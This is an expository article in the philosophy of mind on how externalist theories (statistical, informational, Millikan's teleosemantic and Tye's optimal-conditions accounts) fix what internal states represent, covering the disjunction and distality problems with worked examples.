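# How circumstances fix what an internal state represents: teleosemantic, typical-condition and optimal-condition accounts

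## The shared idea: content is fixed by what a state goes with in the right circumstances

In the philosophy of mind, the content of an internal state is what the state represents, and so what has to be the case for the state to be accurate. A belief that it is raining is accurate if it is raining and inaccurate if it isn't. Perceptions and memories have content in the same sense, and many people think some patterns of firing in the brain do too. A theory of content tries to explain how these states get their content. Nothing in the chemistry of a group of neurons makes their firing represent dogs rather than cats, or represent anything at all.

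Many philosophers favor externalism about content, the view that what a state represents depends partly on its connections with things in its owner's surroundings or past. On this view, two people could be physically identical at some moment and still have thoughts about different things.

According to one family of externalist theories, an internal state represents whatever it goes with in certain privileged circumstances. The theories differ on whether these are the circumstances that explain past success, the ones that usually hold, or the ones in which the system works best.

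### A mistake that disappears

A woman sees a fox across a field at dusk and takes it for a dog. Call the resulting state of her brain S, and suppose that a dog at her feet in daylight would also cause S. We would ordinarily say that S represents a dog and that she has made a mistake, because the animal is a fox.

On the simplest causal theory of content, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) compared causal theories with the older idea that a representation resembles what it represents. Resemblance runs in both directions, so it can't explain why a portrait represents its sitter but the sitter doesn't represent the portrait. It also can't determine which of two identical-looking tigers is represented, whereas causation can, because only one of them left a given set of tracks.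 Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that a photograph is of Judy and not her identical twin Trudy because Judy played the right part in producing it.

A fox caused S tonight, so the crude theory implies that S represents a dog or a fox. There is a fox in the field, so S is accurate and the walker has made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to anything else that causes S, because the theory counts every cause of S as part of what S represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) has a similar example, in which a woman called Joan takes a small fox for a cat, with the same result. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because the unwanted content always contains an "or". The problem is to explain why a state that dogs cause, and that foxes sometimes cause, means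 "dog" and not "dog or fox".

Fodor shows that frequency alone can't make S represent only dogs, even if dogs cause S regularly and foxes hardly ever do. Suppose S occurs a hundred times, ninety-five times because of a dog and five times because of a fox. "Dog" fits ninety-five of these occasions and "dog or fox" fits all hundred, so if a state represents what it correlates with best, S represents "dog or fox". Robert Cummins, in the chapter *Covariance II*, adds that even the fox counts as a reliable cause if the occasion is described in enough detail. That fox, at that distance and in that light, would presumably cause S every time.

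S has other unwanted causes besides foxes. A dose of LSD, an electrode or the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" might also produce it. And every dog that the walker sees causes S by way of a pattern of light on her retina, which is itself a closer cause of S. These cases differ, since the fox leads to an error but nothing has gone wrong when a question brings dogs to mind. *Robustness without asymmetry* argues on such grounds that "the disjunction problem" is a label for a cluster of problems, and that nobody should assume they have a single solution. That seems right, and it limits what we should expect from any theory in the family. These theories apply most naturally to states that respond to what is in front of their owner. Mendelovici (2012) points out in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* that defenders of these theories need not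 hold that every representation gets its content in this way, since complex ones might inherit theirs from simple ones.

### Smoke, spots and bus bells

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, gave a test for the sense of "means" in "Smoke means fire." One cannot say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles," because if he hadn't got measles, the spots didn't mean measles. Grice called this natural meaning. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but one can add that the conductor has made a mistake and there are plenty of seats. Grice called this nonnatural meaning.

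Like the bell, thoughts can be false. But the bell gets its meaning from people, and Grice explained nonnatural meaning by what speakers intend their audience to believe. A theory of content can't explain thoughts that way, because intentions have content themselves and the explanation would be circular. So the theorist has to start with the smoke, which needs no interpreter, and explain how a state can be false.

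Fred Dretske set out the starting point most exactly, in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. In the summary he wrote two years later, Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines information by a conditional probability. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, the probability of petrol is 1.

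Dretske had reasons for requiring certainty, although the requirement seems excessive. Suppose a probability of 0.9 were enough, and the probability of B given C and the probability of A given B were both 0.91. Each link in the chain would pass the threshold, but the probability of A given C could be as low as about 0.83 (0.91 × 0.91). A copy of a copy could then fail to carry the original message even though each act of copying met the threshold.

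This definition makes false information impossible, because if the probability is 1, then s is F. Since foxes at dusk also produce S, the walker's state does not carry the information that a dog is present. At most it carries the information that a dog or a fox is present. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that certain structures acquire, through learning, the role of carrying a particular piece of information, and that a false belief occurs when an instance of such a structure fails in that role. Error is then possible because what a state does on one occasion can differ from what it does in some privileged set of cases.

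### The schema

Most of the proposals for closing that gap have the same form. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, describes the strategy as defining a situation in which only the thing that a symbol refers to can cause the symbol to occur. In a slightly fuller form:

> S represents F if and only if, in circumstances C, S occurs when and because F is present.

"When" here is short for "when, and only when", so S covaries with F in C. The "only when" half excludes foxes from what S represents, because they don't set S off in C. Cummins brings out why the other half matters: if some dogs failed to set S off even in C, one could ask why S doesn't represent just the dogs that do, perhaps the black-and-white ones. "Because" excludes coincidence. If two telephones always ring together by pure luck, the ringing of one carries no information about the other. Theorists differ over what kind of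 connection "because" requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Dennis Stampe, an early causal theorist, had in mind a causal relation between individual things, Fodor a lawful connection between properties, and Dretske an informational connection.

C stands for the content-fixing circumstances, the ones in which a state's covariation with a property settles its content. (Mendelovici calls these "content-endowing conditions".) For the walker, let C include daylight, a short distance and a clear view. In those circumstances dogs produce S and foxes don't, so S represents a dog. The walker's S occurs outside C, at dusk and across a field. Its content is still "dog", but no dog is there, so S misrepresents.

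S misrepresents when it occurs without F outside C. This can't happen inside C, because S and F go together there by definition. Any theory of this form therefore implies that in some circumstances a state cannot be wrong. Fodor recognized this in 1984 and was willing to accept it if a workable theory required it. Mendelovici thinks we shouldn't accept it, since a whole species might get something wrong in the same way every time.

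The three accounts define C differently. On a statistical account, C is the set of typical circumstances, those that hold most often, relative to a stated population, place and period. On Millikan's account, C is the set of what she calls Normal conditions, those that explain how a mechanism performed its function on the past occasions that led to its being kept. On Michael Tye's account, C is the set of optimal conditions, those in which a system's detecting states work as well as they can. Tye's account follows the schema most closely. The blog post *Tye's new take on pain* discusses a formula from a paper by Tye and Brian Cutter. On this formula, a state represents that it is raining, for example, because in optimal conditions its owner goes into the state if and only if it is raining, and the rain causes the owner to do so.

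The three accounts will probably agree on a clear afternoon in a park. But suppose the walker's people have always lived in a valley that is foggy for eleven months of the year. Typical conditions are then foggy, and in fog both dogs and foxes set off S. Optimal conditions occur only on the few clear days. Normal conditions are those that contributed to the successes for which the mechanism was kept, and these conditions may have been rare.

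Millikan's account fits the schema less neatly than the other two. The schema is about the producer of a state, the mechanism that makes it, and what the state occurs because of. Millikan's account is about the consumer, the mechanism that uses the state, and what had to hold for that use to succeed. These can differ, as in Mendelovici's example of a state that food set off in an animal's ancestors. Suppose the state was worth having because the food was nourishing. On Millikan's view the state then represents a source of nutrients, even though being nourishing has no effect on whether the state occurs. Fitting this into the schema requires loosening "because", so that the presence of F explains why acting on S worked and need not explain why S arose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on teleological theories, too, not all of them have this form.

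### What a heart is for

Millikan's account belongs to teleosemantics, the family of theories on which content depends on functions. The notion of function comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Most teleosemanticists explain this difference by the heart's history. Earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood, which is why hearts exist today, and the noise was a side effect. A selected function is the effect for which a trait or mechanism was kept, by natural selection, learning or a similar process.

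Karen Neander's 1991 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, makes this precise for physiology. An item's function is to do whatever items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on genes, including through relatives) and that caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the item. The function therefore depends on what past items of the type did, not on what this item does or can do. A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we call it a failing heart.

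Functions attract theorists of content because an item can have a function without performing it. This seems to let them say that S is supposed to go with dogs even on an evening when it goes with a fox. "Supposed to" carries no moral weight here, and teleosemanticists regard statements about functions as plain descriptions of history. Functions can also pick out one cause among several. The height of a column of mercury depends on both temperature and air pressure, so the same tube could serve as a thermometer or as a pressure gauge, and its function determines which of the two it measures. An instrument gets its function from its designer's intentions, whereas natural selection provides functions without a designer.

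Selection need not take evolutionary time. People can represent skyscrapers, for example, though nobody supposes that evolution equipped them with a skyscraper detector. Dretske appealed to conditioning, David Papineau to learning, and Justin Garson has argued that the differential retention of structures within one brain should also count as selection. Functions can also change. A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that evolution selected for flight, but flight is no longer their function, so some philosophers tie functions only to recent selection. On a rival view, which goes back to Cummins, a part's function is its contribution to some complex activity of the whole system, regardless of the part's history. Critics reply that malfunction, the feature that teleosemantics most needs, is hard to explain on this view.

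### Whether a state represents, and what it represents

A theory of content has to explain what makes a state a representation at all and what makes it represent one thing rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry remarks that the debate has concentrated on the second question, and the schema also focuses on it.

Fodor's coin example shows why the first question needs its own answer. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket changes very slightly with heat. It covaries with air temperature if body temperature is held constant, and with body temperature if air temperature is held constant. Fodor saw no grounds for choosing between these as what the coin represents, and surely it represents neither. Yet the schema assigns the coin a content as soon as somebody specifies a C. Covariation is everywhere, and most of it represents nothing. A teleosemanticist can exclude the coin because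 its diameter has no function of the relevant kind and no consumer uses it. A theory that relies on frequencies alone needs some other reason to exclude it.

### Three tests for a choice of circumstances

Any proposal about C must meet three requirements. It must allow for error, so that S can occur without F. It must pick out a single content, such as "dog" rather than "dog or fox" or "dog in good light". And it must describe C without relying on meaning, truth, belief or anything else that already involves content. Fodor treated this third requirement as the minimum for a naturalistic theory, one that fits content into the world that the natural sciences describe. A proposal can easily meet the first two requirements by violating the third. For example, "circumstances in which she identifies animals correctly" allows for error and yields "dog", but "correctly" assumes what the theory was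 supposed to explain.

Dretske's 1981 proposal shows how meeting one test can make it harder to meet another. He held that the circumstances that fix content are those of a learning period. While the walker is learning about dogs, a teacher makes sure that S comes to respond to dogs. If a fox sets S off after the lessons are over, S is false.

Fodor objected that there is no moment when learning stops and use begins, and that the proposal does not explain the content of innate states. His main objection was that if a fox at dusk sets S off after the lessons, a fox at dusk would also have set it off during them, had one come by. So the training linked S with dogs or foxes all along, and the proposal fails the second test. Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected her. But then the teacher's intention to reward only responses to dogs settles the content of S, and intentions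 have content, so the proposal fails the third test instead.

Stampe, a colleague of Dretske's at the University of Wisconsin, had earlier made a different proposal in his 1977 paper "Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation", which did much to start the modern discussion. In one of his examples, the number of rings in a tree stump represents the tree's age, because a tree adds one ring a year in normal weather. In a drought year it may add none, and the rings will then give the wrong age. Stampe called the conditions under which a representation is accurate "fidelity conditions", and these are the same as C.

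Fodor asked two questions about this example that apply to the whole family of accounts. The first is why good weather counts as a background condition and not as part of what the rings represent, since they might represent age together with the absence of drought. The second is why rings that form in other conditions should represent the tree's age, even if we grant that rings that grow in normal conditions do. "In C, S represents a dog" does not by itself determine what S represents outside C, for example at dusk. A defender of the schema needs some reason why content carries over from C to other conditions.

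In 1984 Fodor could find only one way to justify giving faulty tree rings the same content as good ones, which was to appeal to their function. If tree rings were Nature's calendar, the faulty rings and the good ones would have the same function, and so they could have the same content. He concluded that representation depends on the natural functions of cognitive mechanisms, and that tree rings represent only because people read them.

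Fodor later changed his mind and rejected every theory that relies on a situation in which only the right cause can produce a state. He labelled such theories "type 1". He proposed instead that foxes cause S only because dogs do, while dogs would still cause S even if foxes didn't. He thought this dependence could pick out dogs as what S represents without any privileged circumstances. Boghossian argues that it can't, because the dependence holds only if dogs alone cause S in some possible situation, which makes Fodor's own theory type 1 as well.

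Teleosemanticists instead developed the appeal to functions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits Millikan with the first full formulation of their approach and counts Stampe among the few who anticipated it. Stampe thought that representation without functions was possible in principle, as with the tree. But for living things and for language, he doubted that statistical normality would explain much and preferred to speak of conditions of well functioning.

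## Typical circumstances: content as the usual or most informative correlation

Several theorists since Stampe have been more hopeful than he was that statistics can determine content. They hold that what a state represents depends on how often it occurs with and without various things in typical circumstances, not on its function or history. However, "what the state usually goes with" can mean several things, and the same state can have different contents depending on which is meant.

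If content is fixed by the usual correlation, a state represents whatever is most likely to be present when the state occurs. *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* (Aizawa, 1994) describes the philosopher Dan Lloyd's theory that a state r represents the event o for which P(o | r) is highest. Lloyd excludes disjunctions such as "dog or fox" by allowing only natural events as candidates. For example, fertilization, gestation and birth are parts of one natural event, reproduction, whereas giving birth and withdrawing $10,000 from a bank make up only an artificial one.

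On the most-informative version, a state R represents the property F whose probability it raises by the largest factor, P(F | R)/P(F). If it rains on one day in ten, but on half of the days when R occurs, then R raises the probability of rain fivefold.

On the usual-environment version, a state represents whatever it covaries with where its owner normally lives. Bartlett, in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, calls this the causal covariation theory and traces it to Gilbert Harman, who wrote in 1982 of a state's role "within an assumed normal context". On Harman's view of color experience, the color you experience the sky as having depends on the sky's color where you normally live, so a permanent move to a world with inverted colors would eventually change what your experience represents.

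### An alarm that is usually false

An invented example shows how these versions differ. A small animal encounters 1,000 situations, and a predator is nearby in 20 of them. An alarm state R occurs in the animal's brain in 19 of those 20. It also occurs in 98 of the other 980, when the wind or some harmless creature rustles the leaves. Every rustle causes R, and R never occurs without one, so there are 117 rustles and 117 alarms.

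| Candidate | Situations in which it is present | Alarms during which it is present | Factor by which R raises its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 20 (2%) | 19 of 117 (16%) | 8.1 |
| No predator | 980 (98%) | 98 of 117 (84%) | 0.85 |
| Rustle | 117 (11.7%) | 117 of 117 (100%) | 8.5 |

If the choice is between "predator" and "no predator", the most-frequent version implies that the alarm represents the absence of a predator, which is absurd. Its defenders could reply that an absence doesn't cause anything and that an alarm can represent only its causes. But then the alarm would represent the rustle, since the rustle is present every time.

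The most-informative version handles that pair much better. A predator is about eight times as likely given R, and the absence of one is slightly less likely, so R can represent a predator even though 84% of alarms are false. This seems right for an animal that loses little by running from the wind but could die if it ignored a predator. However, the rustle scores even higher than the predator. The usual-environment version also favors the rustle, because in this animal's surroundings R occurs when, and only when, there is a rustle, and usually without a predator.

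### Usher's theory

Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) develops the most-informative version. On his theory, a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, whatever actually caused it on a given occasion. He measures this by mutual information, which in the form he uses is the logarithm of the factor in the table, so the same candidate comes first.

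Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, state the theory as two conditions. A state Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if and only if:

- P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ) for every other thing Sⱼ (call this the cause condition);
- P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ) for every other state Rⱼ (call this the rival-state condition).

Suppose dogs, wolves and fat cats can all trigger a group of neurons called DOG. DOG meets the cause condition for dogs if dogs trigger it more reliably than wolves or cats do. Another group, MAMMAL, may also respond to dogs, but a dog is more likely to be present when DOG fires than when MAMMAL fires, so DOG also meets the rival-state condition.

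Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, argues that when we compare possible causes of one state, we should ask how often each cause produces the state, not how often each is present when the state occurs. He mentions a vulnerable animal whose "danger" state produces many false alarms, much like the animal above. The alarm occurs in 95% of situations with a predator and 10% of those without one, so "predator" is a better candidate for the state's content than "no predator".

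This also answers Fodor's point that "dog or fox" fits all hundred occurrences of S and "dog" only ninety-five. To find P(S | dog), we also need to know how often a dog was there and S did not occur. Suppose the walker came across dogs on 100 occasions and foxes on 50. Then dogs caused S 95% of the time and foxes 10% of the time, while the figure for "dog or fox" is 100 in 150, or 67%. When two causes exclude each other, the figure for "one or the other" is a weighted average of their separate figures, so "dog" scores higher than "dog or fox" whenever dogs trigger S more reliably than foxes do. A fox can also cause an error without any malfunction, because Usher regards errors as a normal result of categorizing things with a noisy brain.

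The theory has trouble with mimics. The dronefly is a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee, so predators avoid it. Artiga and Sebastián suppose that bees and droneflies each set off a predator's avoidance state 60% of the time. Neither then meets the cause condition. If bees evolved to look slightly less like they do now, the state would represent droneflies, and we could no longer explain why the predator avoids harmless prey. Robert Rupert, who uses only the cause condition and applies it only to natural kinds, seems prepared to accept such results. He discusses females whose mate-choosing state correlates better with males of another species, and suggests that the state may represent those males.

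Artiga and Sebastián also object that the theory makes content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what a frog's state represents. This is a fair objection to the most-frequent version, but it doesn't seem to apply to the cause condition, because killing bees at random doesn't change how reliably a bee triggers the state.

The rival-state condition causes a different problem, because it implies that two states can never represent the same thing. Suppose our animal also has a visual state V that occurs when it sees a predator, and that the probability of a predator is 90% given V but only 16% given R. R then no longer represents a predator, simply because the animal also has a more reliable visual state. Artiga and Sebastián make this point about sight and hearing, which can both track the path of one object. Letting states share a content when their probabilities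 are nearly equal wouldn't help, because 90% and 16% are far apart. Usher could drop the rival-state condition, which Rupert's theory does without, but he would then need another way to stop MAMMAL from representing dogs.

Rupert allows near ties among causes, so that a state can mean "this or that" if two kinds trigger it about equally well. By that rule, the predator's state would mean "bee or dronefly", so it would never be wrong about droneflies. As Artiga and Sebastián put it, nothing in the statistics distinguishes an ambiguous concept from a systematic mistake.

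### Why nearer causes win

The rustle's narrow victory over the predator does not depend on the particular numbers. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(F | R)/P(F) = P(F and R)/[P(F) × P(R)] = P(R | F)/P(R) ≤ 1/P(R).

The last step holds because P(R | F) can't be more than 1, so no candidate can score higher than 1/P(R), which is 1/0.117, or about 8.5, in the alarm example. The rustle reaches that maximum because every rustle triggers R. A predator could at most equal it, and only if predators never came quietly. So a distal cause, one further out in the world, can never score higher than a cue that matches R perfectly. The equation also shows that the most-informative version and the cause condition always rank candidates in the same order, since P(R) is the same for all of them.

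Anything sufficient for R gets the same maximum score as the rustle, 8.5, however rare it is. Examples are a gust strong enough to rustle the leaves and a predator treading on dry leaves. If we count all of these as candidates, none scores higher than all the others, so R represents nothing. Information theorists normally use "mutual information" for an average that also takes account of the occasions when R or F is absent. This average breaks the tie, but in favor of the rustle, which shares 0.52 bits with R, while the predator shares only 0.06.

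*Greatest surprise reduction semantics* (Weissglass 2020) proposes a more recent causal theory, also built on information theory, where the surprise of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability. The amount by which R reduces the surprise of F, measured for one event at a time, is again the logarithm of P(F | R)/P(F), so the same upper limit applies.

A cue doesn't have to match the state perfectly to win. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, consider a chain in which a distal cause X produces a nearer cause C, and C produces the state R. They assume that causes raise the probability of their effects. They also assume that once we know whether C occurred, knowing about X tells us nothing more about R. It follows that

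P(R | X) − P(R) = [P(C | X) − P(C)]/[1 − P(C)] × [P(R | C) − P(R)].

Unless X always produces C, the fraction in the middle is less than 1, so X raises the probability of R by less than C does. For example, if some predators make no noise, the rustle predicts the alarm better than the predator's presence does.

The same reasoning applies further along the causal chain. If some rustles fail to move the eardrum enough, the internal state correlates more closely with the eardrum's movement than with the rustle, and it may correlate more closely still with activity in the auditory nerve. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of the fusiform face area, which researchers usually take to represent faces. Its activity probably depends even more closely on activity in the thalamus, an earlier stage of visual processing, so on this kind of theory the face area would represent events in another part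 of the brain. Restricting the theory to good viewing conditions doesn't help, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because the image on the retina is still a nearer cause in good light.

Roche and Sober call this the distality problem. They tested whether seven purely probabilistic theories, and 240 combinations of them, could solve both it and the disjunction problem. Each failed to solve at least one of the two. Among the seven, only the most-frequent version can favor the distal cause. In one case they constructed, the distal cause is present in 67.6% of the state's occurrences and the nearer cause in 63.2%, which is possible because the state sometimes occurs without the nearer cause. But the most-frequent version can't favor "dog" over "dog or fox". Roche and Sober found a strange formula that can solve both problems, P(F | R)² − P(F)². However, they have no reason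 for squaring the probabilities, and the formula fails in the realistic case where dogs and foxes both make the state more likely.

Their result applies only to theories that use nothing but causes and probabilities, so it doesn't cover Lloyd's, which excludes "dog or fox" as artificial. Lloyd also requires a state to have at least two inputs and to represent a single event that affects them all. For example, his simple device Squint moves forward when two light sensors fire together, and its signal represents a light where the sensors' fields of view overlap. Under this rule, the signal represents something in the world beyond either sensor. But in the alarm example, the rustle is also a single event that affects both ears, so the state would represent the rustle rather than whatever caused it.

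Chris Eliasmith, whose theory is close to Usher's, adds a different restriction. A state can't represent something if a computation inside the brain accounts for the correlation between the two, which would exclude the thalamus. Artiga and Sebastián reply that many people define computations as operations on representations, which would make the proposal circular. They add that it would prevent brain states from ever representing other brain states, as some surely do, and would still not exclude light or "face-looking things" outside the head. They think function might select the right cause in the chain. But they acknowledge that if a state correlates more closely with a nearer cause than with the one it represents, it is unclear what the correlation contributes.

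One could accept that the alarm represents a rustle. This is not unreasonable for a small animal with one fixed response, but it is much less plausible for people, since we can think about bees and not only about things that look like bees.

### Whose environment, and over what period?

All of these probabilities depend on which situations we count. Suppose, in a variation on the example, that in the dry season R occurs for 95% of predators and 60% of deer. In the wet season, damp leaves muffle a predator's steps, so R occurs for only 40% of predators but still for 60% of deer. If we ignore the rustle, the cause condition implies that R represents a predator in the dry season and a deer in the wet season. Over the whole year, the answer depends on when predators visit. If they visit equally often in both seasons, R occurs for about 68% of them and represents a predator. If three-quarters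 of their visits are in the wet season, R occurs for about 54% of them and represents a deer. We could also count only situations in this animal's life, or those in the lives of its herd or its whole species, including members that live on islands without predators.

Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem. Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* describes a widely held rule, going back to Hans Reichenbach, that a conclusion about a single case should use the frequency in the most specific class for which one has a well-supported and fairly precise estimate. The rule suits an investigator but doesn't work well as a theory of content, because it would make what an animal's state represents depend on how much data somebody had collected. And if we always preferred the more specific class, we would end up with Cummins's fox at that distance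 and in that light, which causes S every time.

The choice of period raises a similar difficulty. Information theory normally assumes that a source is ergodic, which means roughly that a long enough sample will show the same frequencies as the source itself. Isaac (2018) argues that possible violations of this assumption suggest a new way to explain misrepresentation. A state's correlations in one period might differ from those in another, and the difference could count as error. This explanation would still require a way to choose which period sets the standard.

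Millikan rejected statistical accounts partly for this reason. According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, she objected that too many conditions and too many causes count as statistically normal. A red face may come from sunburn, exertion, overheating or embarrassment, and none of these is unusual. She also pointed to very cautious warning signals, which animals often give when there is no danger. Usher's theory can answer the point about warning signals, as the alarm example shows, but the question of which conditions to count remains.

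The best reply, which Usher gives, is that we need only a ranking, and a ranking can stay the same across many choices of reference class. To decide whether a cell represents faces or houses, we can use a neutral context and assume that situations favoring one answer balance those favoring the other, instead of counting every situation the animal might be in. The cause condition makes this easier in one respect, because P(R | face) doesn't depend on how common faces are, so an experimenter can show as many faces as she likes. But it does depend on how the faces appear, including their distance and lighting, so anyone who calls a set of viewing conditions "neutral" has already chosen a reference class.

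So the reply works where every reasonable choice of population, place and period gives the same ranking, as may well be true of dogs and foxes for someone who mostly sees animals at close range. Where the ranking changes, as it does for predators and deer, the theorist should probably say that R represents a predator relative to one choice and a deer relative to another. This may be unacceptable if we want a theory of content to help explain behaviour, since it would be odd to explain why an animal ran by citing a content that its state has only relative to last year's weather.

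### Boorse and typical function

Typicality can also enter a theory of content through functions. In "Health as a Theoretical Concept" (1977), Christopher Boorse defined a part's normal function as its statistically typical contribution to the survival and reproduction of individuals in a reference class. The class is an age group of one sex of a species, such as adult female deer. Pumping blood is the normal function of hearts in such a class because that is how they typically help their owners survive. Boorse counted an individual as healthy if its parts were ready to perform their normal functions on typical occasions with at least typical efficiency. A heart that pumps far less blood than most hearts in its class is therefore defective. This lets Boorse distinguish working parts from failing ones without appealing to past natural selection.

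A theorist of content who adopted this view would conclude that R represents a predator, because the alarm aids survival by helping the animal escape predators. Running from a rustle does no good unless a predator made it, so the 19 true alarms may save the animal's life, while the 98 false ones contribute nothing to its survival. Usefulness would settle content, as in teleosemantics, but it would be usefulness typical of the present population and would not have to explain how the mechanism arose.

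"Typical" has to mean something different here from what it meant in the table. A part's typical contribution has to be the way it helps most members of the class, even if it seldom does so, rather than what it does on most occasions. Most alarms contribute nothing, just as most sperm never fertilize an egg. We also still need to specify the period over which we count contributions. If an infection blinded most adults for a month, nobody would say that eyes had lost the function of seeing. Boorse can count over a longer period, but the further back he goes, the more his account resembles a historical one.

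### Measuring what a cell represents

Statistical accounts are attractive partly because researchers can measure the correlations these accounts rely on. They can record from a cell, show the animal many stimuli and estimate how often each one makes the cell respond. Artiga and Sebastián trace this approach to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's 1959 work on the visual system of cats. Many neuroscientists still identify what a cell in early vision represents by finding the stimulus most likely to make it respond strongly. They don't need to know how the cell evolved or what it did in the past.

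Usher thinks that ignoring history also gives better results when a cell's responses change. He describes experiments by Freedman and colleagues (2001) in which monkeys learned to sort pictures one way and then had to sort them another way. Some cells in the prefrontal cortex responded at first to cats and later, in Usher's description, to animals with long legs. He argues that on a historical theory these cells should probably still represent cats, because they responded to cats for most of their history, whereas on his own theory they now represent animals with long legs.

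A teleosemanticist could answer that the new training gave the cells a new function, much as a penguin's flippers lost the function of flight. Usher responds that anyone who says this has picked the latest training only because it matches what the cells do now. But the latest training also explains why the cells respond as they do, which seems to be an independent reason for picking it. The two theories would assign different contents to a cell that now responds best to something its latest training never rewarded, and recording from that cell would not show which theory was right.

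## Millikan: the conditions that explain past success

On Millikan's theory, what a cell represents depends on why the mechanisms that make and use its signals exist, so what the cell does now can't settle it. She presented the theory in her 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*, starting from an account of what functions are.

### Proper functions

Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives a rough definition of the functions she has in mind, which she calls "proper functions". An item has the direct proper function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier items (or a copy of a copy), those items did F partly because of the properties it shares with them, and it exists because they did F. An item has the derived proper function of doing F if an earlier device with the function of doing F produced it, and that device, in its circumstances, normally does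 F by producing an item like this one.

A heart has the direct function of pumping. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) illustrate derived functions with a chameleon in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Millikan. The mechanism that changes the chameleon's skin has the direct function of making the skin match whatever the chameleon is sitting on, which hides it from predators. On a tartan blanket, the mechanism might produce a pattern that no chameleon has displayed before. The pattern has no direct function because it doesn't copy any earlier skin pattern, but it has the derived function of hiding this chameleon on this blanket. If the mechanism is faulty, the pattern may be wrong and fail to hide the chameleon, but hiding it will still be the pattern's function.

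Millikan looks to history mainly because of failures like this, or like that of a heart too damaged to pump. A broken can opener doesn't get its function by resembling openers that work, since a piece of driftwood can look just like an oar without being one. She points out that the typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate, so a function can't be defined as what typical items of a kind achieve either.

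Millikan offers her definition as a theory of what functions are, much as "water is H₂O" is a theory of what water is, not as an account of what people mean by the word. The fact that William Harvey discovered the heart's function without knowing about natural selection is therefore no objection to it. For the same reason, she gives little weight to imaginary counterexamples, such as a chance duplicate of a person, whose organs would have no functions under her definition.

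### Producers, consumers and Normal explanations

According to Millikan, a representation always stands between a producer and a consumer that natural selection or learning has fitted to each other. For example, when a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The beaver that slaps is the producer, and the beavers that dive are the consumers.

Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* describes a mechanism in red-backed salamanders, the producer, that generates an internal state in response to odors that come mostly from predators, especially garter snakes. Another mechanism, the consumer, responds to that state by reducing the salamander's foraging.

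To find out what the state represents, we ask how its consumer did its job on the past occasions that account for the consumer's survival. Millikan calls the answer a Normal explanation, and the conditions it must include are the Normal conditions. These explanations vary in detail. For the heart, the least detailed one includes a supply of oxygen, a closed circuit of blood vessels and regular electrical impulses. A more detailed one adds where the impulses come from, and a complete one would include even the constancy of gravity.

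On Artiga's definition, a state R represents S if and only if R stands between a producer and a consumer with the right functions, and the least detailed Normal explanation of how the consumer performed its functions has to include S. A salamander that stops foraging loses chances to eat and mate, so stopping in response to a snake's odor helped its ancestors only when a predator was nearby. The state that makes it stop therefore represents a predator rather than the odor, even though the odor causes the state and probably correlates with it more closely. So the theory can favor a distal cause over a nearer one, which most purely statistical theories can't do.

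Millikan thinks simple signals also have directive content, which depends on what they have the function of bringing about. A beaver's tail slap represents danger and directs other beavers to take cover. She calls such signals "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Artiga argues that anyone who accepts this within Millikan's framework must treat every representation as pushmi-pullyu, so no belief would be purely descriptive.

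### Mapping rules

A beaver's slap represents danger at a particular place and time. Millikan explains this by counting the slap's place and time as parts of the signal. A slap at place p and time t corresponds to danger at p and t, so a later slap represents a later danger. She calls this kind of correspondence a mapping rule. Diving saved beavers when slaps corresponded to dangers under this rule and wasted their energy when they didn't, so the correspondence is part of the Normal explanation of how diving helped.

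The honeybee's dance has a richer rule. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in a figure of eight, waggling as it goes along the middle. The angle of this waggle run from the vertical corresponds to the direction of the nectar relative to the sun, and the length of the run corresponds to the distance. A run ten degrees further from the vertical represents nectar ten degrees further from the direction of the sun. The watching bees are the consumers. Their ancestors found food by following such dances, and this worked when there was nectar at the place the rule assigned to the dance.

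The rule also gives content to new dances, such as one at exactly 84 degrees to the vertical, which perhaps no bee has ever performed. The mechanism that produces dances has the direct function of sending bees in a direction that matches the dance's angle. A dance at 84 degrees therefore has the derived function of sending them 84 degrees from the sun, just as the new pattern had the derived function of hiding the chameleon.

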